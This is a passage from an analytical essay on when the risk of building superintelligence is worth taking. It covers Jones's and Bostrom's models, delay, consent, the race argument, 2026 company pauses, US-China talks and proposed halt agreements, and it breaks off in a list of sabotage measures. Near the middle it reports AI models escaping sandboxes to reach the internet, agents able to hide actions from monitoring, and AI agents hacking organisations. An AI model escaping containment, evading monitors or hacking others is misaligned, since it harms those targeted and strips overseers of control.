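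The break-even risk also depends on the value given to a catastrophe, which has so far been 0. Suppose B is 1.25 and she is mostly worried about a future in which AI systems run the world but people live on in reasonable comfort. If she values that future at half of the halted one, her break-even risk rises from 20 to 33 per cent. If she is mostly worried about a permanent tyranny that she considers worse than extinction, and values it at −0.5, her break-even risk falls from 20 to 14 per cent.

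She should compare her break-even risk with her estimate of the risk from powerful AI, because weak AI would change little either way. The economist Charles Jones points out that the kind of AI that could transform living standards is also the kind most likely to pose an existential risk. If her break-even risk is 20 per cent, and she gives a 50 per cent chance that such AI is possible and a 30 per cent chance that it then causes a catastrophe, she should favour a halt. The 30 per cent is above her break-even risk, even though her overall risk is only 15 per cent.

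The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, is one of the few people who have stated their own break-even risk. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), he describes his "Faust parameter", the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says it might be as high as 0.02, which amounts to a B of 1.02. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger, and he had to explain that it was the risk he would accept.

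He also gives a probability of about 2 per cent that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction. He gives a similar or perhaps higher probability that it plays a central part in *saving* humanity, and this second estimate supports his conclusion (that research should proceed "with extreme caution") more than the Faust parameter does. If AI removes as much risk as it adds, h equals p, and any B above 1 favours building. Someone who shared his Faust parameter and his hopes but put the risk from AI at 10 per cent should favour a halt, because her break-even risk would be only about 4 per cent.

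### Why rejecting a halt leaves delay open

The comparison so far is between building AI now and never building it, and most of the people with high estimates whose policy views are on record favour something in between. Suppose that waiting lowers the risk from p to p′ but costs a share c of the value of the good future. Building now is worth (1 − p)B, and building later is worth (1 − p′)(1 − c)B. Since B appears in both, it cancels, and delay is better when

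(1 − p′)(1 − c) > 1 − p

If waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 15 per cent, it is better as long as it reduces the value of a good outcome by less than 5.9 per cent.

Someone can reject a permanent halt to AI because its benefits would be very large. That reason doesn't count against a delay, since she would still get the benefits, a bit later and with a better chance of surviving. To oppose delay as well, she has to believe either that waiting would not make AI much safer or that it would have serious downsides.

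For people who expect great things from AI medicine, the main harm of delay is the deaths that occur in the meantime. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts these at 170,000 a day from disease, ageing and other causes. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.8 per cent of everyone alive. If these deaths were the only harm, reducing the risk from 20 to 15 per cent would justify a delay of between seven and eight years. If nobody used the time to make AI safer, p′ would equal p and no delay would be justified.

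### What wealth and longer lives are worth

Jones has done the most to work out how large B might be. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper that a journal published the following year, he begins with a society that can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody. (He says that the risk figures are made up.) Another year is worth it if the extra growth outweighs the lives put at risk, which means

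g > δv

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, expressed in years of consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes around $40,000. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk, society should therefore keep the AI running until v has risen from 6 to 10.

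How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off, which economists call the curvature of utility and measure with a parameter γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. The value of life then rises slowly, so society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling. People approach it quickly, and further growth then adds little compared with what they would lose through extinction. Society should therefore stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total extinction risk of 4 per cent.

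If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should never switch the AI on, even when γ is 1, because the growth rate is then only five times the risk and a year of life is already worth six years of consumption.

Jones's second model is closer to the break-even calculation, because society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 per cent a year or immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. The AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that society should accept in each case.

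| Curvature of utility (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth makes the future only about 8 per cent better, so B is 1.08. Accepting a 15 per cent risk requires a B of 1.18. If the woman with that estimate has this attitude to money, she cannot justify building AI by economic growth alone, however spectacular, but she can if she expects AI to double the length of people's lives, since 10 per cent growth and a halved death rate together bring B to 1.41. Longer lives count for so much because they come "in the same units" as existential risk. An extra year of life directly offsets a lost one, whereas extra consumption soon adds little utility.

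Much therefore depends on the value of γ and on a medical forecast. Jones favours values of γ above 1, in line with a large economic literature. At 1 or below, his second model implies that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. He also notes that a very poor person gains far more from extra consumption than the average American does, and could reasonably take a bigger gamble to get it.

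The medical forecast deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because in the model the death rate halves as soon as society adopts the AI and would not fall otherwise. New treatments take years to test and distribute, and some might come from ordinary research or from narrow AI tools that a halt could still allow. Counting those treatments in the halted future lowers B.

Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the model to include economic growth without AI and pauses for safety work. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses. In his corrected version, some pause is optimal in certain cases where the original had found none, as one would expect from the delay formula.

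A later paper asks what society should pay to make the risk smaller. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP) to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP every year, if the spending works. (One can't simply multiply by 15 for a 15 per cent risk, since people cannot pay more than they have.)

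Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce the risk is worthwhile in most scenarios of his fuller model, even with no weight on future generations. For the United States that is about $300 billion, far more than anyone now spends on AI safety. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes this as diverting money from the AI race to safety research. So someone who estimates the risk at 15 per cent, below her break-even level of 29 per cent, still has good reason to want a large and expensive effort to reduce it.

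### Waiting while people die

Bostrom is known partly for warning about existential risk, and his 2026 paper surprised many of his readers. In it, he rejects the comparison of AI development to Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, but the disease will if it is left untreated, and successful surgery would add many years of life.

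Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about another 1,400 years on average. Launching would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 per cent (the break-even formula with B at 35). If AI medicine added only 20 years, B would be 1.5 and the threshold 33 per cent. In the PDF, Bostrom concludes that it is "clear" that people alive today would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. The online version has "plausible" instead, which seems the better word.

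The 97 per cent figure is about life expectancy, and Bostrom does not present it as a risk anyone should be happy to take. It depends heavily on valuing a year of life more than 1,300 years from now as much as next year. With future years discounted at 3 per cent, the middle rate in his paper, his formula gives a B of 1.8 and a threshold of 44 per cent.

The threshold falls further if there is a limit to how much a longer life is worth. Bostrom concedes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Someone who would refuse the coin toss however many extra years it offered must value the longest possible life at less than twice her current one. Counting only length of life, her break-even risk is below 50 per cent. If she would also refuse any number of extra years at odds of four to one in her favour, it is below 20 per cent. These bounds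 come from her attitude to risk, so better medicine would not change them.

In the rest of the paper, Bostrom assumes that people can choose when to launch and that the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances. It is best to launch once another year of research would save fewer life-years than would be lost to ordinary deaths in that year. The table shows the optimal delay when the risk falls by 10 per cent of its current level each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

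| Assumption | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after AI twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years worth progressively less | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

In Bostrom's model, the longest delays come when safety research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. If research removes 90 per cent of the risk each year, a short wait is enough, and if it removes hardly any, waiting achieves little. A starting risk of 50 per cent justifies waiting for years in every row, so the model does not support someone with an estimate that high who wants to proceed immediately, unless she thinks safety research is making almost no progress.

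Bostrom makes a short delay look deadlier than it would be by converting a remaining life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of one in 40 a year. Among eight billion people that would mean 200 million deaths a year, whereas his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. The difference evens out over a whole lifetime, because death rates climb as people age, but the effect of a short delay depends on how many people die in the next few years. Using the actual death rate in his basic formula raises the optimal delay for a starting risk of 20 per cent from eight months to about 11 years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the people now alive would age during the delay, but it would still be a matter of years.

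Bostrom then considers whether to pause before or after companies have AGI. He favours pausing after, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because he expects a "safety windfall" once researchers can experiment on the real system instead of its weaker predecessors. In one scenario, AGI would by default arrive in five years with a starting risk of 20 per cent. If the people in charge could choose any date, they should build it at once and then hold it back for 1.3 years.

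His case for hurrying depends on the assumption that the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months after AGI arrives, 25 per cent for the next year and 5 per cent after that. Nobody has measured these rates. If the early drop in risk turns out to be small, there is little reason to rush towards AGI to get it. Even with the full drop, the risk after those first 1.3 years is still about 10 per cent.

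The plan also requires developers to stop just when they would lose the most by stopping. In a version of the model with safety tests, the best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that the tests are only useful if decision-makers let the results change what they do. He lists many ways a pause could backfire and declines to draw any policy recommendation from the models alone.

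A medical breakthrough that did not depend on AGI would strengthen the case for waiting. If it became clear that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years anyway, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people now alive could still expect to see it.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom's calculation covers only people who are alive today. He calls this a person-affecting perspective and contrasts it with an impersonal one, which also counts people whose existence depends on what we do. Jones does give weight to future people, but he treats the certain death of 10 per cent of the population as equivalent to a 10 per cent chance of extinction, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people feel otherwise. One reason is that survivors of the first disaster could rebuild and have descendants,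 whereas extinction would rule out every later generation.

If those generations count, even a tiny reduction in risk can justify a delay. Suppose humanity could otherwise flourish for a million years. Putting off the benefits of AI by ten years would lose about a thousandth of 1 per cent of that future, so by the delay formula the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by even a thousandth of a percentage point. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile from an impersonal perspective if they reduced existential risk.

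If humanity needs advanced AI to flourish for a million years, a *permanent* halt would forfeit most of the value that impersonal views are concerned with. Someone who cares mainly about future generations therefore has a much stronger reason to wait until AI is safe than to renounce it. On Bostrom's reading, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to want superintelligence eventually.

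Waiting is risky on the impersonal view too, because something else might destroy humanity first. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background risk against the one-off risk of deploying AGI. In the model, humanity should stop waiting when another year of safety work would reduce the AI risk by no more than a year's background risk. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and safety work removes 3 per cent of the remaining AI risk each year, humanity should deploy AGI once the AI risk has fallen to about 3 per cent. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found it more worrying that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

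Jones found that giving the future more weight, by lowering the discount rate, can either lower or raise the highest acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and a singularity that leaves death rates unchanged, that risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. If the singularity also halves the death rate, it rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because all the later generations would live longer too. The second result holds only when the alternative is never to use AI, so it does not justify recklessness. Somebody who cares that much about later generations would lose very little by waiting a few decades to make those generations' long lives more secure.

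Governments do not reason this way in practice. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments could not, because acting consistently on concern for the far future would require people alive today to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. They show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, which agrees with Jones's result on spending. A person can therefore support expensive precautions without holding any view about the far future.

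The case for building soon at a risk of 15 per cent seems to depend on a person-affecting view, or something close to it, unless waiting would achieve nothing. Bostrom may not hold such a view himself. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom writes that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, though it might be part of a more plausible ethics.

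### Risks imposed on other people

The comparison with surgery has a flaw that none of these calculations can fix, because a heart patient chooses the risk for herself, while whoever launches superintelligence imposes it on eight billion people. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's paper on this ground in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), arguing that the launch would need informed consent and that Bostrom's silence on the subject suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which Häggström admits might be too much, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

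Häggström also doubts that people want what Bostrom's model assumes they want. He thinks that if you asked the average person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would more likely ridicule the question than name a figure, even one as low as 1 per cent. He cites no survey, but his guess is plausible, since even Aaronson, an enthusiast for knowledge, puts his limit at 2 per cent.

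However, healthy people may underestimate how much they will want to go on living when they are old. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. Their relatives and other proxies had expected them to give up more. The study shows that old people value staying alive, but patients who won't give up two months of a year for excellent health seem unlikely to gamble the whole year.

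The objection is stronger when we consider individuals rather than averages. In the modest case, where AI medicine adds 20 years to everybody's life, the average threshold is 33 per cent. But a man with five years left gains from a launch at any risk below 80 per cent, while a girl with 70 years left gains only if the risk is below 22 per cent. At a risk of 30 per cent, a launch raises average life expectancy but shortens hers by seven years. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off, who include the old and the sick, would favour an earlier launch. That might be the right way to divide a benefit, but it is harder to accept as a reason for exposing a child to a risk that is bad for her so that someone else can live longer.

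Supporters of building AI can reply that nobody has consented to a halt either, including patients who will die of diseases that AI would have cured. This is a good reason to take the harms of a halt seriously, but the two cases are not quite parallel. Most people think it is worse to endanger someone's life than to fail to rescue them. A society that waits can also decide to build next year, unless a temporary pause becomes a permanent ban, as Bostrom fears.

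Majority consent has its own weakness, since it would let 51 per cent of people gamble with the lives of the other 49 per cent. But someone with a high estimate of the risk could at least accept that condition and still hope to see AI built. The statement Geoffrey Hinton signed in 2025 also makes public support a condition for lifting the ban it calls for on superintelligence. A person whose break-even risk is well above her estimate can sign that too, because her calculation determines only how she would vote.

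## Whether a halt could be agreed and enforced

The break-even calculation assumes that somebody can choose between building and halting. Many people with high estimates say nobody can, because no one can make everybody stop, and a developer who stops alone only leaves the technology to someone worse. Dario Amodei gave a version of this view on 30 November 2026, when he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". As Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely.

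The benefits belong in the break-even calculation, and the claim about safety amounts to a lower estimate of the risk. Only the worry about authoritarian states concerns whether a halt is possible, and it is a much stronger argument against stopping alone than against stopping together.

### The race argument

The case for a careful developer to keep building assumes that its rivals will carry on if it stops, that its own system would be less dangerous than theirs, and that staying at the frontier gives it some influence over how safely everyone else builds, because governments and competitors largely ignore a company with an outdated model. Someone who accepts these premises can think the risk of catastrophe is very high and still think that building is the developer's safest option.

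Some illustrative figures show how the argument works. Suppose that the careful developer's system carries a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe and the rival's carries 75 per cent. A general halt carries 5 per cent, because someone might evade it. If the careful developer stops and the rival doesn't, the risk rises from 50 to 75 per cent. But stopping might also bring about a general halt, by alarming governments or by removing a competitor whom the others were afraid of. If the probability of that is q, the risk after stopping is

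0.05q + 0.75(1 − q)

This is lower than 0.50 only when q is greater than 0.25/0.70, or about 36 per cent. Few people would think one company's withdrawal has that high a chance of ending the race, so on these figures the developer should build.

A general halt is still far safer than either course. The race argument therefore gives a developer no reason to oppose a general halt, and a strong reason to seek one while building. To prefer building even to a general halt, the developer would need the argument from benefits, which at a 50 per cent risk holds only if the good AI future is worth at least 1.9 times the halted one.

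The 36 per cent is also less robust than it looks. Each row below changes one thing in the example.

| Change to the example | Chance of a general halt needed to justify stopping alone |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| The careful developer's system carries a 70% risk | 7% |
| The careful developer has only a 40% chance of finishing first | 14% |
| The careful developer has a 10% chance of securing a general halt while it builds | 42% |
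| A good AI future is worth 1.25 times the halted one | 49% |

A careful developer that joins a race may lose it. People who make the race argument tend to give this too little attention and compare a world in which the careful developer wins with one in which it stops. If the developer has a 40 per cent chance of winning, joining lowers the overall risk only from 75 to 65 per cent. That reduction may disappear if its presence makes the rival hurry, and it grows if its example makes the rival more careful.

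A columnist in The Jakarta Post explains the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company pursues its own interest and all of them may end up with the worst outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma, every player does better by defecting, whatever the others do. In the example, however, the careful developer would rather halt if its rival does, because it then faces a 5 per cent risk by halting and a 50 per cent risk by building. This is an easier situation, which game theorists call an assurance game, and the players mostly need proof that the others have stopped.

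A rival that puts the risk from its own system at 3 per cent would want to break a halt that everyone else kept, because being the only one to build would bring it enormous power at what it considers a small risk. How hard it is to agree a halt therefore depends on how many of the people able to build the technology share the high estimates of risk. Given how widely the surveyed researchers disagree, some of those people will not share them, so an agreement would need enforcement as well as proof of compliance.

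The same columnist thinks the United States should seek an agreement with China, and that it has no reason to develop AI at full speed even if it fails to get one. His evidence is that countries began to show nuclear restraint only after the Soviet Union also had the bomb. That is a fair argument for rough parity in weapons that people control, but it doesn't apply well to loss of control, because a second developer could also lose control of its AI.

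### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models, took effect in February 2026 without that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

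This is what one would expect from a developer that believes its rivals will carry on. It also casts doubt on the premise that the careful developer's system is safer, because competition has now loosened that developer's rules. If the loss of such commitments raised the risk its system poses from 50 to 60 per cent, the threshold for stopping alone would fall from 36 to 21 per cent. A company that accepts the race argument could still promise to stop if its main rivals verifiably stop too.

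Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work later in the year. In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company suspended training of its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

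On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic's delay is longer and did not follow a specific incident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company will not begin pretraining its next model until at least January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that Amodei would extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by then. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help create its successors,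 although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to competition and to investors, who had bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in its stock market debut eleven days before the announcement.

So competition does not make every pause impossible. The race argument depends only on the weaker claim that a company cannot stop for long enough to matter without losing its place. Even advocates of a halt broadly accept this. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Anthropic's six weeks would use up about a quarter of that time, and its American rivals are presumably closer behind. A pause of the same length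 may also now set a company back further. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. A rival with the same advantage could make almost twelve weeks' worth of its earlier progress in six.

The pauses are weaker evidence about whether others would follow. OpenAI responded to Anthropic's announcement by echoing the call for guardrails, but it did not match the delay. Still, a pause of a few weeks with a planned restart is a weak signal. An open-ended stop by a leading company might alarm a government far more, and nobody has tried one.

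The incidents of 2026 offer limited support for the idea that careful developers build safer systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main ones. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic's systems hacked three organisations, Google's Gemini hacked three companies and Meta's Muse hacked one. Anthropic has the best claim to be the careful developer in this group, but its record looks much like Google's.

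Such counts partly depend on how hard each company looked. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, while Google disclosed its own after a newspaper asked. Developers do differ in how forthcoming they are, but that is far from enough to show that one company's superintelligence would be 25 percentage points less likely to cause a catastrophe.

Influence is the hardest premise to test. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, and Amodei wants the law to require evaluators inside every AI company. If that happens, Anthropic's standing will probably have helped. That benefit has to be weighed against the investment a leading company attracts to the race and the rules it relaxes to keep up.

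Amodei also wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This conflicts with the race argument, which implies that a developer should continue as long as its rival is worse, even if it puts the risk from its own system at 50 per cent. A developer with that estimate hardly believes it can build safely. Either Amodei does not fully accept the argument or he expects never to face the choice. The scaling policy, with its condition about a lead over competitors, is closer to the argument than his essay is.

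### What governments agreed to

If individual companies can't stop for long, governments would have to act together to stop them. The United States has so far preferred to let companies regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the four layers each company sets up: controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee that reviews the audits and makes the company fix what they find. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

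The signatories agreed on deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they are to hire the auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees are also to meet by the end of January. A new federal task force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by early February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

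None of these commitments limits how capable a model anyone may train, or how soon. The accord does show that fierce competitors will accept the same obligations when these are easy to meet and a president invites them to sign. If the auditors turn out to be independent, they might one day give companies some of the assurance that a joint pause would need, though verifying a pause is a different task from checking whether a company's controls work.

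The American talks with China are similar. At a summit in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also planned a regular dialogue, to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

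Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the United States had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

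The public statements from Shenzhen don't fit very well with the usual assumption among supporters of the race argument that China would refuse a halt or cheat on it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi asked for coordination on safety. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. These statements don't commit China to anything, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the leader. But they leave open whether China would sign a halt that bound both sides, and the United States has not settled the question by offering one.

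Bessent said that American companies must keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, but also that China is probably "many years behind" in building its own chips. If he is right about the chips, the United States has more room to slow down than his first remark suggests, though a lead in chips need not mean an equal lead in models.

### MIRI's proposed agreement

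Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement of a kind that governments have so far not discussed. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people kept using existing systems. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council that could later admit others.

The limits depend on how much computation a developer uses to train a model, which the draft measures in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs).

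| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, and the coalition monitors the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The ban starts below the present frontier. It would prohibit training new models on the scale of R1, for which the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, which used about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because no one knows how much computation a dangerous model would need, and setting it too high could be fatal.

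Verification relies on tracking chips, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones from a few suppliers. The coalition would first locate existing chips, using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers, inspections and intelligence services. It would then track every new chip from the factory. Anyone who wanted to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together would have to put them in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors at the facility would check whether the owner was running existing models or training new ones.

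Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would take roughly two to four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on numerical precision, so someone with a small hidden cluster could break the rules, but only slowly.

The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could monitor them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower protections. Specialised systems such as self-driving cars would remain legal.

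Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If a country kept trying to build superintelligence, coalition members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then try other ways to disrupt the project. The halt would end once conditions were safe enough. Those conditions might include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, and a single development project under global monitoring.

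Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for a halt does not exist, and propose to approach it in stages. They believe that leaders would act if they understood the danger. The events of autumn 2026 are mildly discouraging. After months of widely reported incidents, Trump and Xi discussed what Trump himself calls superintelligence, and Trump still rejected global rules. But he may have discussed it without thinking it might kill everyone.

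### Evasion, better algorithms and concentrated power

A secret project is the obvious threat to any such agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that it is hard to predict how well their safeguards would work, and that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

A halt could reduce the risk of catastrophe even if someone might evade it. As a rough calculation, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone secretly builds superintelligence, and that such a system is as risky as the rival's, at 75 per cent. Over twenty years, the chance that somebody succeeds is 18 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe is about 14 per cent. That is much higher than the 5 per cent in the example, but still far below the 50 per cent risk of letting the careful developer build. For someone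 who puts the risk of building openly at 15 per cent, the same halt would barely reduce the risk, if she also puts the risk from a secretly built system at 75 per cent. People with moderately high estimates therefore have more reason to doubt a halt than people with very high ones.

Scher and colleagues also worry that a country might openly break the agreement. Because the agreement lets existing chips remain in use, a country that left could quickly start a large training run. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might give everyone else a decade or more of warning, but they judged that governments would be even less likely to accept this.

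Algorithmic progress is a more serious difficulty, because it could defeat the agreement without anyone cheating on chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that takes sixteen chips now would take about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors who began with data centres would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if possible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

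This explains why they want to ban the research, a measure they say they dislike. It also makes their whole proposal depend on that ban, which is its least reliable part. An improved algorithm is harder to track than a chip from a known factory, because it can begin as one person's idea. Ten thousand researchers may be few enough to register, but a handful of them could make progress in private, and their governments might be glad to help.

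A halt becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait. Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They warned that once AI could do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would need to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Amodei says that models cannot yet create their successors without human involvement, but METR's finding that AI nearly doubles Anthropic's rate of progress suggests that they are not far from doing much of the research. An agreement signed in 2027 might therefore need to be considerably more intrusive than the 2025 draft.

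Many people who fear AI also fear such an agreement. It would give a few governments control over the world's most powerful computers and the right to watch the people who know how to program them, and these powers could remain after they were no longer needed. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict publication of nuclear research.

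Their comparison is fair if the alternative to a halt is one company with a superintelligence that obeys it. It is less persuasive to someone who expects several companies to stay roughly level, with courts and elections still working. She might notice that one of the council's two founding members is an authoritarian state. Since a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction in her view, even a small chance of one would count heavily against a halt. Narrow legal powers and openness would reduce that chance, but Scher and colleagues offer these as likely safeguards and do not claim to have shown that they would last for decades.

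### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states that cannot trust one another to stop might still be able to deter one another from racing. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when they wrote it. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking. Without verification, they argue, each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would carry on. This is a good objection to a promise alone, but a weaker one to MIRI's draft, which includes verification and the threat of force.

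The alternative proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues is a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to build superintelligence and loses control of it, its rivals may die along with everyone else. If it keeps control, it could dominate them. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and the prospect of sabotage deters the state from trying. The race argument assumes that a leader who stops will lose, but Hendrycks and colleagues claim that a leader who presses on for dominance will lose too.

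They describe a ladder of increasingly drastic measures:

1. Espionage against a developer's staff, messages and buildings.
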